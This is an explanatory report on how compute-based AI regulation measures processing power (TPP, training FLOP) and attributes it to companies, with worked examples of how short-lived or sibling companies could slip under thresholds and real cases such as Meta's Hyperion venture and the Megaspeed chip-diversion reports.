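# Tracking who owns AI compute when companies are short-lived

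## What is counted, and which company it is counted against

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Governments have begun to use it to decide which companies must file reports, test their models or apply for licences, because nobody can build a leading AI model without a great deal of it. Such rules require measuring compute and attributing it to someone, in practice nearly always a company. But a person or a larger firm can set up several companies in a week, own or rent hardware through each, and close them within months. Tracking who owns AI compute means connecting those companies to one another, to the people behind them and to the machines.

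The case for regulating AI through compute rests on physical facts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (a supplier can keep it from someone), with a very concentrated supply chain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer can estimate the compute for a model before training and others can verify it afterwards, though it treats a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, not a measure of danger. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because these points hold for chips and training runs but not for the company named on the invoice.

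### Capacity, measured in TPP

People use "compute" to mean both hardware and the work that hardware does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the amount of compute in a task to the distance a car travels. A chip's performance is then something like the car's speed.

US export controls go by speed. Their unit is total processing performance (TPP), and the formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs those controls:

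TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main licensing threshold, with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest TPP counts.

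NVIDIA's datasheet lists the SXM version of the H100, a widely used AI chip, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero. According to a footnote, performance without it is half as much. The export rule counts only performance without the shortcut, which is 989.5 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives 15,832. Starting from the chip's 8-bit performance gives the same result.

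A compliance officer who missed the asterisk would put the H100's TPP at 31,664, on the wrong side of a licensing threshold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip with a TPP below 21,000 can qualify for case-by-case review for export from the United States to China if it meets further conditions. A chip above that line faces a presumption of denial. Relying on product names can cause a smaller error, because the H100 also comes as a PCIe card, for which the datasheet figures give a TPP of 12,104. An inventory that records only "H100" could therefore be off by nearly a quarter.

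Published comparisons may use different export thresholds. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold, but the chip's total processing performance of 15,832 is only 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800. IFP probably used the lower threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips with high performance per square millimetre.

TPP can be added up across chips, so a thousand H100s have a total of about 15.8 million. The number of new chips needed to reach any fixed total keeps falling. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. TPP doesn't measure use, so an H100 in a warehouse has the same TPP as one that has run day and night for a year.

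### Operations, measured in FLOP

AI laws mostly go by distance. They count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into training a model, with typical thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26. The more direct way to estimate the total starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

An H100 running constantly at its peak of 989.5 trillion operations a second would perform 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day. Real training runs achieve much less, because chips wait for data and sometimes fail. If the chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak, it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A single H100 would then need 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need 29 days. So a company could exist for only three months and still complete a training run of the size these laws address.

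The other method estimates compute from the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to use either method. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adds that the developer must keep a record of how it made the estimate.

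The choice of method affects who can check the result. A company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it can roughly estimate compute from the hardware without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, lists this kind of outside verification among the advantages of compute as a measure. Estimating compute from the model requires facts that often only the developer has.

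Two parties can honestly report different amounts of compute for the same run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a data-centre operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. A regulator who compares a cloud provider's logs with a developer's filing should therefore expect some gaps, but a gap that large could also hide a second run half the size of the declared one.

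There is also no agreement on what counts as training. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which one model produces for another to learn from. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, then allowing specific exclusions. A wider definition makes it more likely that some of the work took place at a different company on different chips. None of these definitions includes serving the finished model to customers, even though this can use far more compute than training did if the system is popular.

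### Four roles around the same chips

TPP describes a chip and training FLOP describes a model. Neither number identifies a company, and four different companies may be connected to both the chip and the model.

| Role | What the company has | What it can readily count |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Title to the chips | Chips by type, and so their TPP |
| Data-centre operator | The building, the power supply and the running machines | Chips on site and the hours they run |
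| Renter of capacity | A contract for time on the chips | Chip-hours from each supplier |
| Developer | The model and control over its training | Training FLOP across all suppliers |

One firm can fill all four roles, as when a large technology company trains its own model on its own chips in its own building. The roles can also be split among four separate firms. For example, a finance company buys the chips with borrowed money and leases them to a data-centre firm, which houses and powers them. A reseller takes a block of the capacity for a year, and an AI start-up rents from the reseller by the week to train a model. If the reseller adds only a contract, the start-up and the owner of the hardware may not know about each other.

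A rule written in TPP applies most naturally to the owner or the operator, and one written in FLOP to the developer. Both kinds of rule can easily miss the renter, which needs no equipment or premises and can be replaced by another renter without anything physical moving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule treats several of these roles separately. The exporter applies for the licence, and the facility that receives the chips must screen its remote customers. The application must also list remote users in eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran, and remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places.

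### The company, its parent and the person behind it

That last condition depends on company law. A legal entity is a company, partnership or trust that can legally own property and make contracts in its own name. If a company buys a thousand H100s, the chips belong to the company rather than its shareholders, who as a rule are not liable for its debts.

Forming a company is quick and cheap. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, and in the United Kingdom, the founders send a short filing and a fee to a public registry. The basic government fee in either place is on the order of a hundred dollars or pounds, far less than the price of one H100. The UK registry usually processes an online application within about a day, and Delaware offers same-day handling for an extra charge. Neither filing would show how many chips the new company is going to hold.

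The legal owner is the entity that holds title. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership or control. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the entity, whatever name appears in the register.

Suppose a company formed in March owns the chips, a holding company owns all of its shares, and a listed technology group owns the holding company. The March company is the legal owner and the listed group is the ultimate parent. There may be no beneficial owner in any useful sense, because thousands of investors hold the group's shares and none of them controls it. Now suppose one man owns the holding company through a relative who is the shareholder in name only. He is the beneficial owner. The ultimate parent is the holding company, which may have no staff and share its address with hundreds of other companies. A test based on the headquarters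 of the ultimate parent works well in the first case, but in the second it leads to whichever company the man put at the top, in the country he chose.

A company's short life is little evidence of wrongdoing by itself. Lenders often want an asset held in a special-purpose vehicle, an entity that holds one asset or carries out one transaction, so that the borrower's other creditors cannot claim it. Such a vehicle may close as soon as its loan ends. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, may also be lawful. Short-lived companies still make compute accounting harder, because a regulator that learns of a training run six months later may find that the company it would have asked about the run has dissolved.

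### Where compute accounting came from

Compute accounting is the set of rules for what compute is counted, over what period and against whom. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) traces the phrase to publications from 2020 and 2022. Financial accounting was an early and influential model for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that a company with accounts at several banks can record all its income and spending in one set of books under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, but a company using several cloud providers had no common format for its compute. Records sometimes differed even between divisions of the same firm. The researchers wanted standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to work with large companies on a shared method, and suggested that cloud providers could issue usage reports in a standard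 form.

The CSET proposal is now mainly of historical interest, but its comparison with finance is still useful, partly because of what it omitted. Under the consolidation rules in financial accounting, a parent company generally has to include the subsidiaries it controls in its own accounts. The proposal covered how a company should measure and record its compute, but it had no equivalent rule for adding up the compute of companies under common control.

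Laws with numeric thresholds followed before there was a standard for measuring compute. The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Guidance on measurement was still scarce in 2025, when *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* identified only one openly available set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute that a project uses, so compute is counted by project, regardless of which companies took part.

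Verification researchers have instead counted compute by cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes one definition that covers the compute a customer uses on a specific cluster. The paper's own method compares the total compute use of a set of clusters with the uses their operator has declared, and looks for any compute left unexplained. This can expose an undeclared training run inside those clusters, but not a cluster that was left out of the set. There appears to be no general standard for attributing compute to the owners behind a company, so each law has to set its own test for which companies to count together.

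## How a short-lived company can defeat a compute count

When a law sets its own test for which companies to count together, a short-lived company can hide compute that the test doesn't cover. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls the deliberate version of this compute structuring, defined as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several accounts or days. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.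 If compute follows the same pattern, structuring will become common only after enforcement begins.

Structuring requires intent, but a company-by-company count can miss a group's total compute even when no one meant to avoid the count. For example, a group may have four companies because its lenders asked for four. A rule can therefore close this gap without requiring proof of intent.

Much of the wording below comes from a US proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal would have required AI developers and holders of very large clusters to report to the government. It relied on the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked, so it is useful mainly as an example of drafting.

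### Splitting a holding among sibling companies

In Example A, an invented rule requires any company that holds more than 12 million TPP of AI chips to report. One owner buys 1,000 H100s through four sibling companies, 250 each. Together the siblings hold 15.8 million TPP, but each holds only about 3.96 million, a third of the threshold, so none of them has to report.

The words "any company" create the gap. The duty in the 2024 proposal fell on "covered U.S. persons". According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, these included citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law and anyone located in the country. The definition is broad, but it applies to each person or entity separately. Under wording like this, sibling companies are separate persons unless another clause treats them as one.

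The sibling companies would probably share directors, an address, a lender and technicians, and their chips might be in neighbouring racks. Each of these links can have an innocent explanation. For example, a formation agent may register hundreds of unrelated companies at one address. A regulator also has to find every sibling. Three of the four together hold 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, so an investigator who missed the fourth would conclude that the group had no obligations.

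An aggregation rule would close the gap by adding up the holdings of companies under common control before comparing the total with the threshold. It has to cover companies controlled by individuals as well as those controlled by parent companies. If one woman owns all four sister companies directly, no parent company prepares consolidated accounts, and a test based on the ultimate parent would treat them as unrelated. The rule also has to cover control through loans and contracts, because the shares may be in other people's names.

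A regulator could instead count by cluster. The 2024 proposal also applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with network links of at least 300 gigabits per second. Example A reaches only about a hundredth of that computing speed. With a lower threshold, the regulator would count the siblings' chips together if a fast network joined them, but would still have to decide who possesses a cluster when four companies each own a quarter of it.

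### Passing a training run from one company to the next

In Example B, a cluster of 33,000 H100s trains one model for 90 days. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its peak:

33,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

Three companies run the cluster in turn for 30 days each, passing on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) at each handover. Each performs about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so none reaches 10^26. Seferis and Fist regard this kind of sequential splitting as the most straightforward and economically feasible form of structuring, because the technical work hardly changes.

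The 2024 proposal applied to a person "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", as Mayer Brown quotes it. If a run ends when its operator changes, no company in Example B conducted a run of that size. A regulator could argue that all 90 days were one run, but would then have to say which of the three companies conducted it.

A lower threshold would make the same manoeuvre much more awkward. At 10^25 FLOP, the first company would cross the threshold on its ninth day, and keeping every company below it on this cluster would take at least eleven companies. The EU's cumulative count is better suited to the problem because it counts all the compute that went into the finished model, here 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, however many companies contributed.

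Rules on further training can fail to cover succession. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a covered model became a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company in Example B exceeds that figure, but the rule would not apply because the model it starts with was not a covered model. That model was trained with only 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the bill's main threshold of 10^26.

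*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports leaving open resources out of a developer's count, which is sensible when a start-up builds on a model that strangers published. But if the first company in Example B published its checkpoint, the same exclusion could remove a month of training from the second company's count. A drafter could deny the exclusion when the two companies are related. The paper already objects to counting only the end-to-end training run and to leaving out discarded branches, because developers could use those choices to keep substantial parts of their work from oversight.

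The checkpoint is probably the best evidence of succession, because the second company's work depends on it. The companies would probably also share engineers, code and funding, and the operator's records would show one cluster running with only short breaks between tenants. A suitable rule would require every developer to declare the model it started from and add that model's past compute to its own count. Cloud providers can also look for a split run, but Seferis and Fist's detection method adds up successive workloads separately for each customer identifier. It would miss a run split among three companies registered as separate customers, unless the customer check had already linked them.

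### Existing only between two reporting dates

Suppose a rule requires each company to report the compute it controls on the last day of every quarter. The companies in Example B can each form, train for 30 days and dissolve between two of these reporting dates. Even the whole 90-day run can fit between them in most quarters, which last 91 or 92 days. Requiring companies to report all activity during the quarter helps with those that survive, but a company that dissolves before the filing date will not file.

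In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly notices that would cover planned activities as well as current ones. A covered person would have to report if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" the listed activities. This works well for an established developer, which would have to report before a large run began. But a company formed a week after the filing date would have had no plans on that date because it did not exist. Its founders may have had plans, and the definition of covered persons included individuals, but it is less clear whether a founder plans to "engage in" a training run that a future company will conduct. A drafter should answer that question in the text.

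A short-lived company that rents a lot of compute is easy to spot afterwards if someone combines the right records. The company registry lists the dates it was formed and dissolved, and the cloud provider's invoices list what it rented in between. Few honest businesses spend tens of millions of dollars and dissolve within six weeks of forming. But registries don't record compute, and cloud providers have little reason to check whether a former customer has dissolved.

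Two changes would address the timing problem. First, companies could be required to report when an event occurs, such as signing a contract or crossing a threshold, and to file a final report before dissolving. Second, periodic reports could have to include the highest holding at any time during a look-back period, counting holdings of related companies that no longer exist. That period would have to be long enough that companies couldn't wait it out. Customers could avoid the bank rule's one-day window by waiting until the next morning, and a 30-day window would have the same weakness in Example B.

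### Transferring the chips and dissolving

A company can also file every report on time and leave nobody to answer questions about them. Under the 2024 proposal, the bureau would have followed up a notice with questions on topics such as a model's safety and reliability. The notifying person would have had 30 days to respond, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024). Suppose a lower threshold had applied and the first company in Example B had given notice on the day it started. If the questions arrived ten days later, the answers would be due on day 40. By then the company would have been gone for ten days, and its engineers might be working for its successor.

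The phrase "the notifying person" is a weakness because it places the duty on a company that can cease to exist. Some legal systems let a court restore a dissolved company or let claims against it continue for a time. This can help a creditor recover money, but it doesn't bring back records that nobody kept.

Hardware sales cause a related problem. If one sibling in Example A sells its 250 chips to a new company and dissolves, the regulator can no longer track 3.96 million TPP unless the buyer has to report. The sale would leave a contract, a payment and perhaps a change of insurance. If the chips stayed in the same racks, the data-centre operator would also have a new name on the account. A regulator could match the buyer's chips with the seller's by serial number if someone had recorded the numbers before the sale.

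The remedy is to make more than one party responsible. Both parties to a transfer could be required to report it, and whoever takes over the chips or the checkpoint could also take over the duty to answer any outstanding questions. The people who controlled the dissolved company could remain responsible for keeping its records.

### Having no past revenue or accounts

Lawmakers often want to spare small firms, so they limit a duty to companies above a certain size. They usually measure size by revenue or spending in the previous year. A company formed last month has no revenue or spending from that year, so it can fall below the threshold however much compute it controls.

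In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should apply to large developers and not to particular models. Their sample wording covers an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current year. The second condition can reach a new company, although the company itself holds most of the evidence of its plans. As written, the sample measures each entity separately, but Ball and Ramakrishnan offer it only as an illustration, and elsewhere they refer to closely related groups of entities.

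Example B shows how much a spending test and a compute test can differ. The run uses about 71 million chip-hours, which cost $143 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, or about $48 million for each company. A $1 billion spending threshold would miss the run even if one company did all of it. That may be acceptable in a law aimed only at the largest developers, but a law that requires both 10^26 FLOP and a large past revenue would exempt a well-funded newcomer that had passed the compute threshold.

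Somebody has to supply the $48 million, perhaps through an investment, a loan or a parent company's guarantee, and that funding leaves a trace. A size test could include the revenue of affiliates, so that a new subsidiary of a large firm counts as large from its first day. For a newcomer with no such parent, the test could count money raised and spending already under contract, or the law could drop the size condition above a certain amount of compute.

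### How visible a large cluster is

To the objection that developers could split spending among several companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. A court can pierce the corporate veil and hold owners liable for what their company did. A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat an integrated group as a single employer, and banking regulation has tests for common control.

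Veil piercing and bankruptcy consolidation generally come after a dispute or a failure, which is too late for a regulator that wants to know about a training run before it starts. The labour and banking tests are better templates because a drafter can write similar tests into the reporting duty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that evasion by a frontier company would be particularly obvious because there are few such companies. The Commerce Department made a similar assumption in 2024. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would meet the proposed criteria, all of them well-resourced technology companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

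Egan and Heim explain why a big customer is hard to overlook. Developers prefer one large, interconnected cluster and have to request it in advance because chips are scarce. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below a frontier threshold or far above it, which would leave few borderline cases to investigate. The largest sites can also be identified by their electricity use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households.

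The two examples differ greatly in this respect. The figures below are based on 700 watts per chip, a purchase price of $30,000 per chip and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The prices are round numbers for illustration.

| | One sibling in Example A | All four siblings | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 250 | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 0.18 MW | 0.7 MW | 23 MW |
| Cost of buying the chips | $7.5 million | $30 million | $990 million |
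| Rent for 30 days | $0.36 million | $1.4 million | $48 million |

The companies in Example B don't have to buy the cluster they use. An established operator can own the site and the chips while each company signs a 30-day contract. A company formed last month would struggle to buy the cluster itself, because it would need nearly a billion dollars for the chips, a building and a large power connection, and its lenders and suppliers would want to know who stood behind it. When the companies rent instead, the regulator can still see the cluster but doesn't know that its three tenants are connected. The operator may well know, because it would be unwise to give a new company $48 million of capacity without advance payment or a guarantee. Seeing the cluster therefore helps the regulator's count only if the operator has to report the connection.

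A fixed threshold also falls behind the frontier over time. The cluster in Example B crosses 10^26 FLOP while drawing far less power than the largest runs that Kryś and colleagues describe. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach a legal threshold, so the companies just above it may be much less conspicuous than the handful at the frontier. They also have more to gain from splitting a run.

Growth in training compute makes it harder for the largest developers to hide a run by splitting it among companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that each new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten companies if each had to stay below 10^26. The paper presents the growing number of providers in a split run as a difficulty for whoever has to combine their records, but more providers also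 make it harder for the developer to keep all the contracts, payments and transfers from being connected.

Training across several sites could weaken the visibility argument further. Kryś and colleagues report methods that reduce communication between groups of chips, often by a factor of as much as 500. Start-ups had already used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep scaling. It also reports Mueller's more sceptical view that controlling AI compute in general would require an unrealistic degree of control over all distributed computing.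 Kryś and colleagues are more cautious, because a developer who spreads 33,000 H100s across ten buildings still has to buy or rent all of them.

### Which gaps are plausible at which scale

The research literature on compute structuring appears to contain no documented case of a company formed to stay under an AI compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hypothetical case, and Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt structuring. Press reports or court files may contain a case that researchers have missed. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that structuring is unlikely, because binding thresholds are recent and a successful attempt would be hard to notice.

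At frontier scale, succession between companies is the most plausible gap, because it requires only new contracts for a cluster that stays where it is. Succession also brings the timing gap and the lack of past accounts, since each new tenant is short-lived and has no history. All three gaps depend on a backer whom the operator trusts. Splitting the ownership of a frontier cluster among several companies is also plausible, mostly for financial reasons. Hiding the split from lenders and suppliers would be difficult, but they may have no duty to tell a regulator. A frontier developer could hardly hide 33,000 chips by dissolving the company that owned them, but it could more easily lose the records and the people who would have explained what the chips did.

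For smaller holdings, all five gaps are plausible. One sibling in Example A needs just over 30 servers with eight chips each and about $7.5 million, which a single wealthy backer could provide. A commercial data centre could probably house the servers without a new power connection. At that size, the supplier has less reason to investigate its customer, and the chips are few enough to move when the company closes.

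## Companies known to have held AI chips for others

Many companies hold AI hardware for someone else, and most of them exist because lenders wanted a separate borrower. According to prosecutors and reporters, a smaller number obtained chips for Chinese users despite US export controls. Neither group includes a known case of compute structuring, but these companies are the best evidence of how the ownership of AI chips becomes hard to see and how outsiders have traced it.

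### Financing vehicles

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has a separate owner, lender and user. In October 2025 Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, announced a joint venture to develop the site for about $27 billion. The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Blue Owl's funds hold 80 per cent of it through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which borrowed from bond investors led by the asset manager Pimco. Meta holds the other 20 per cent, manages the construction and the property, and leases the whole campus. The venture's budget doesn't cover the chips, so a rule that counted chips against their legal owner should still attribute them to Meta.

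Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a special-purpose company would raise up to $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips for the Colossus 2 site in Memphis and rent them for five years to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nvidia itself was to invest up to $2 billion. Under that plan, a count by legal owner would attribute the chips to the special-purpose company, which trains no models, rather than to xAI.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, borrows through subsidiaries. Its 2025 prospectus described loan facilities of $2.3 billion and $7.6 billion to separate companies, such as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV. Each borrower holds chips and the customer contracts that are meant to pay for them. CoreWeave owns these subsidiaries outright and discloses them, so adding up their chips is mostly straightforward.

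Such vehicles will probably become more common. Nvidia and six financial partners are setting up a $500 billion pool to help customers buy its chips on credit, according to an August 2026 item in Network World's *Nvidia*. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) advises ring-fencing each data centre on a campus so that the owner can sell it alone or with the others, and says this also makes lenders' checks easier. If an owner follows this advice, a single cluster could have several legal owners, much like the four siblings in Example A.

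Some lawful companies also hide the user's name while a project is being negotiated. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* describes DB Stu LLC, which proposed a data centre in Mount Orab, Ohio, and had local officials sign a confidentiality agreement. Reporters connected it to Meta through its incorporator and formation date, which it shared with a confirmed Meta subsidiary in Wisconsin. Its filings also listed a Delaware company that appears in the paperwork of several other Meta data-centre businesses, including Laidley LLC, which Louisiana utility filings list as the electricity customer for Hyperion. The three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence.

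### When the user must put a vehicle on its own books

Financial accounts can connect a vehicle to the company behind it, but only if accounting rules require the two to be consolidated. Under US rules a majority shareholder normally consolidates a company. A separate test applies to a variable interest entity, broadly one whose shareholders have put in too little money to carry its risks or lack the usual control over it. Another company must then consolidate the entity if it has both:

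- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

International standards use a similar combination of power and exposure to returns. A company may therefore have to consolidate a vehicle in which it owns no shares, and it can avoid consolidating one it depends on entirely.

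Meta clearly has exposure to Hyperion. It owns 20 per cent of the venture and gave a residual value guarantee, under which it may have to pay the venture if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the site has lost too much value. Whether Meta must consolidate the venture depends on whether it has the power to direct the activities that matter most. Meta concluded that it doesn't, and left the venture off its balance sheet. Jonathan Weil questioned that judgment in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, which is understandable because Meta, though the minority partner, builds the site, runs it and is its only tenant.

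Once a lease begins, the tenant records an asset and a liability for the payments it expects to make, which puts part of the obligation back on its balance sheet. Meta's leases initially run for four years, and Meta has to count the renewal periods only if it is reasonably certain to use them. The liability can therefore be much smaller than the cost of the site.

A compute law that borrowed the consolidation test would depend on the same judgments. On Meta's reading of the test, the law would not attribute the venture to Meta, although Meta is the sole user. Accounts also record dollars and seldom give chip counts, and many private companies don't have to publish accounts at all. Published accounts are a good way to discover that a vehicle exists, but a regulator would still need to ask what it holds and who uses it.

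### Megaspeed's owners and officers

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is the most extensively reported diversion case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, gives the same figure for 2022 to 2025 and credits it to Bloomberg and *The New York Times*, but other accounts of Bloomberg's reporting start the period in 2023.

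Megaspeed was formed in 2015 as 7Road International, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), although many reports give the year as 2023. It was then the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November, ownership of Megaspeed passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company then a few weeks old.

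The Business Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* traced this chain through Singapore's company register. Swiftdata owns all 10 million shares in Megaspeed, a multibillion-dollar chip buyer, and the two companies have the same sole director and the same secretary. An interior design firm said that it had occupied Swiftdata's registered address for more than four years and didn't know either company. The design firm also had the same company secretary, so a corporate services provider may have used the address carelessly or without authorisation. A regulator's letter to Swiftdata at that address would still have gone to the design firm.

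The register also did not reliably show who ran the business. It shows Alice Huang leaving Megaspeed's board on 10 November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. But a joint statement with the Commerce Department, published by the Department of Justice (2026), describes an interview with "CEO Alice Huang" in June 2025. The company says she left in August 2025. These dates can all be correct, because a chief executive need not sit on the board. Anyone who checked only the list of directors would have missed her for the 19 months before that interview.

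C4ADS traced the ownership further and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. The uncertainty matters legally as well as politically, because some US chip restrictions depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to press reports, Alice Huang controlled Megaspeed, but these reports are weaker evidence than a document showing who funded and directed Swiftdata.

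Head Topics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*, a repost of a Reuters story, describes foreign affiliates formed in Delaware and Australia in 2024 with the same 29-year-old man as sole officer. His listed home address was a newsagent's shop in rural Victoria. A woman there who said she was his mother said he had nothing to do with the Singapore company, although the register shows him on its board for seven weeks in 2023. The Australian filing named the Singapore parent as shareholder, so the link between the companies was on public record, but it was difficult to find anyone who could answer for them.

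### Who paid for Megaspeed's hardware

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. Internal records that Reuters reviewed help explain this growth. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

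That total mixes equipment orders with deposits, loans and data-centre agreements, so it isn't a count of chips and can't be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of imports. It also includes about $300 million of cloud contracts between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes. Consolidated accounts would cancel out those contracts.

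The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about $3.45 million per system. If the systems are alike, Apex's deposit may have covered roughly the full price of the hardware, and Megaspeed would have held title to machines that its customer had largely paid for.

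That price would fit a rack of 72 chips, which Megaspeed advertises. If all the systems are racks of that kind and the entries don't overlap, the systems contain about 76,000 chips, more than twice as many as the cluster in Example B.

Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies and received a pledge of some of their assets as security, according to a person quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The same person said such prepayments are common between data-centre firms and their customers. The arrangement resembles lawful chip financing, except that the money comes from a customer instead of a lender. Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips abroad in many cases until new US rules in November 2026 required licences for some of these rentals.

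The records identify Apex as a contracting party, but they don't identify the end users of the computing power, which is the most important fact for a regulator, or show whether Chinese firms used that power remotely. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, named Alibaba as the primary customer, but the three could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test.

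### Whether Megaspeed's chips went to China

Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting the servers by shipping them to China, which is different from renting capacity in Malaysia to a Chinese company. No court or agency has publicly found that Megaspeed shipped the servers to China.

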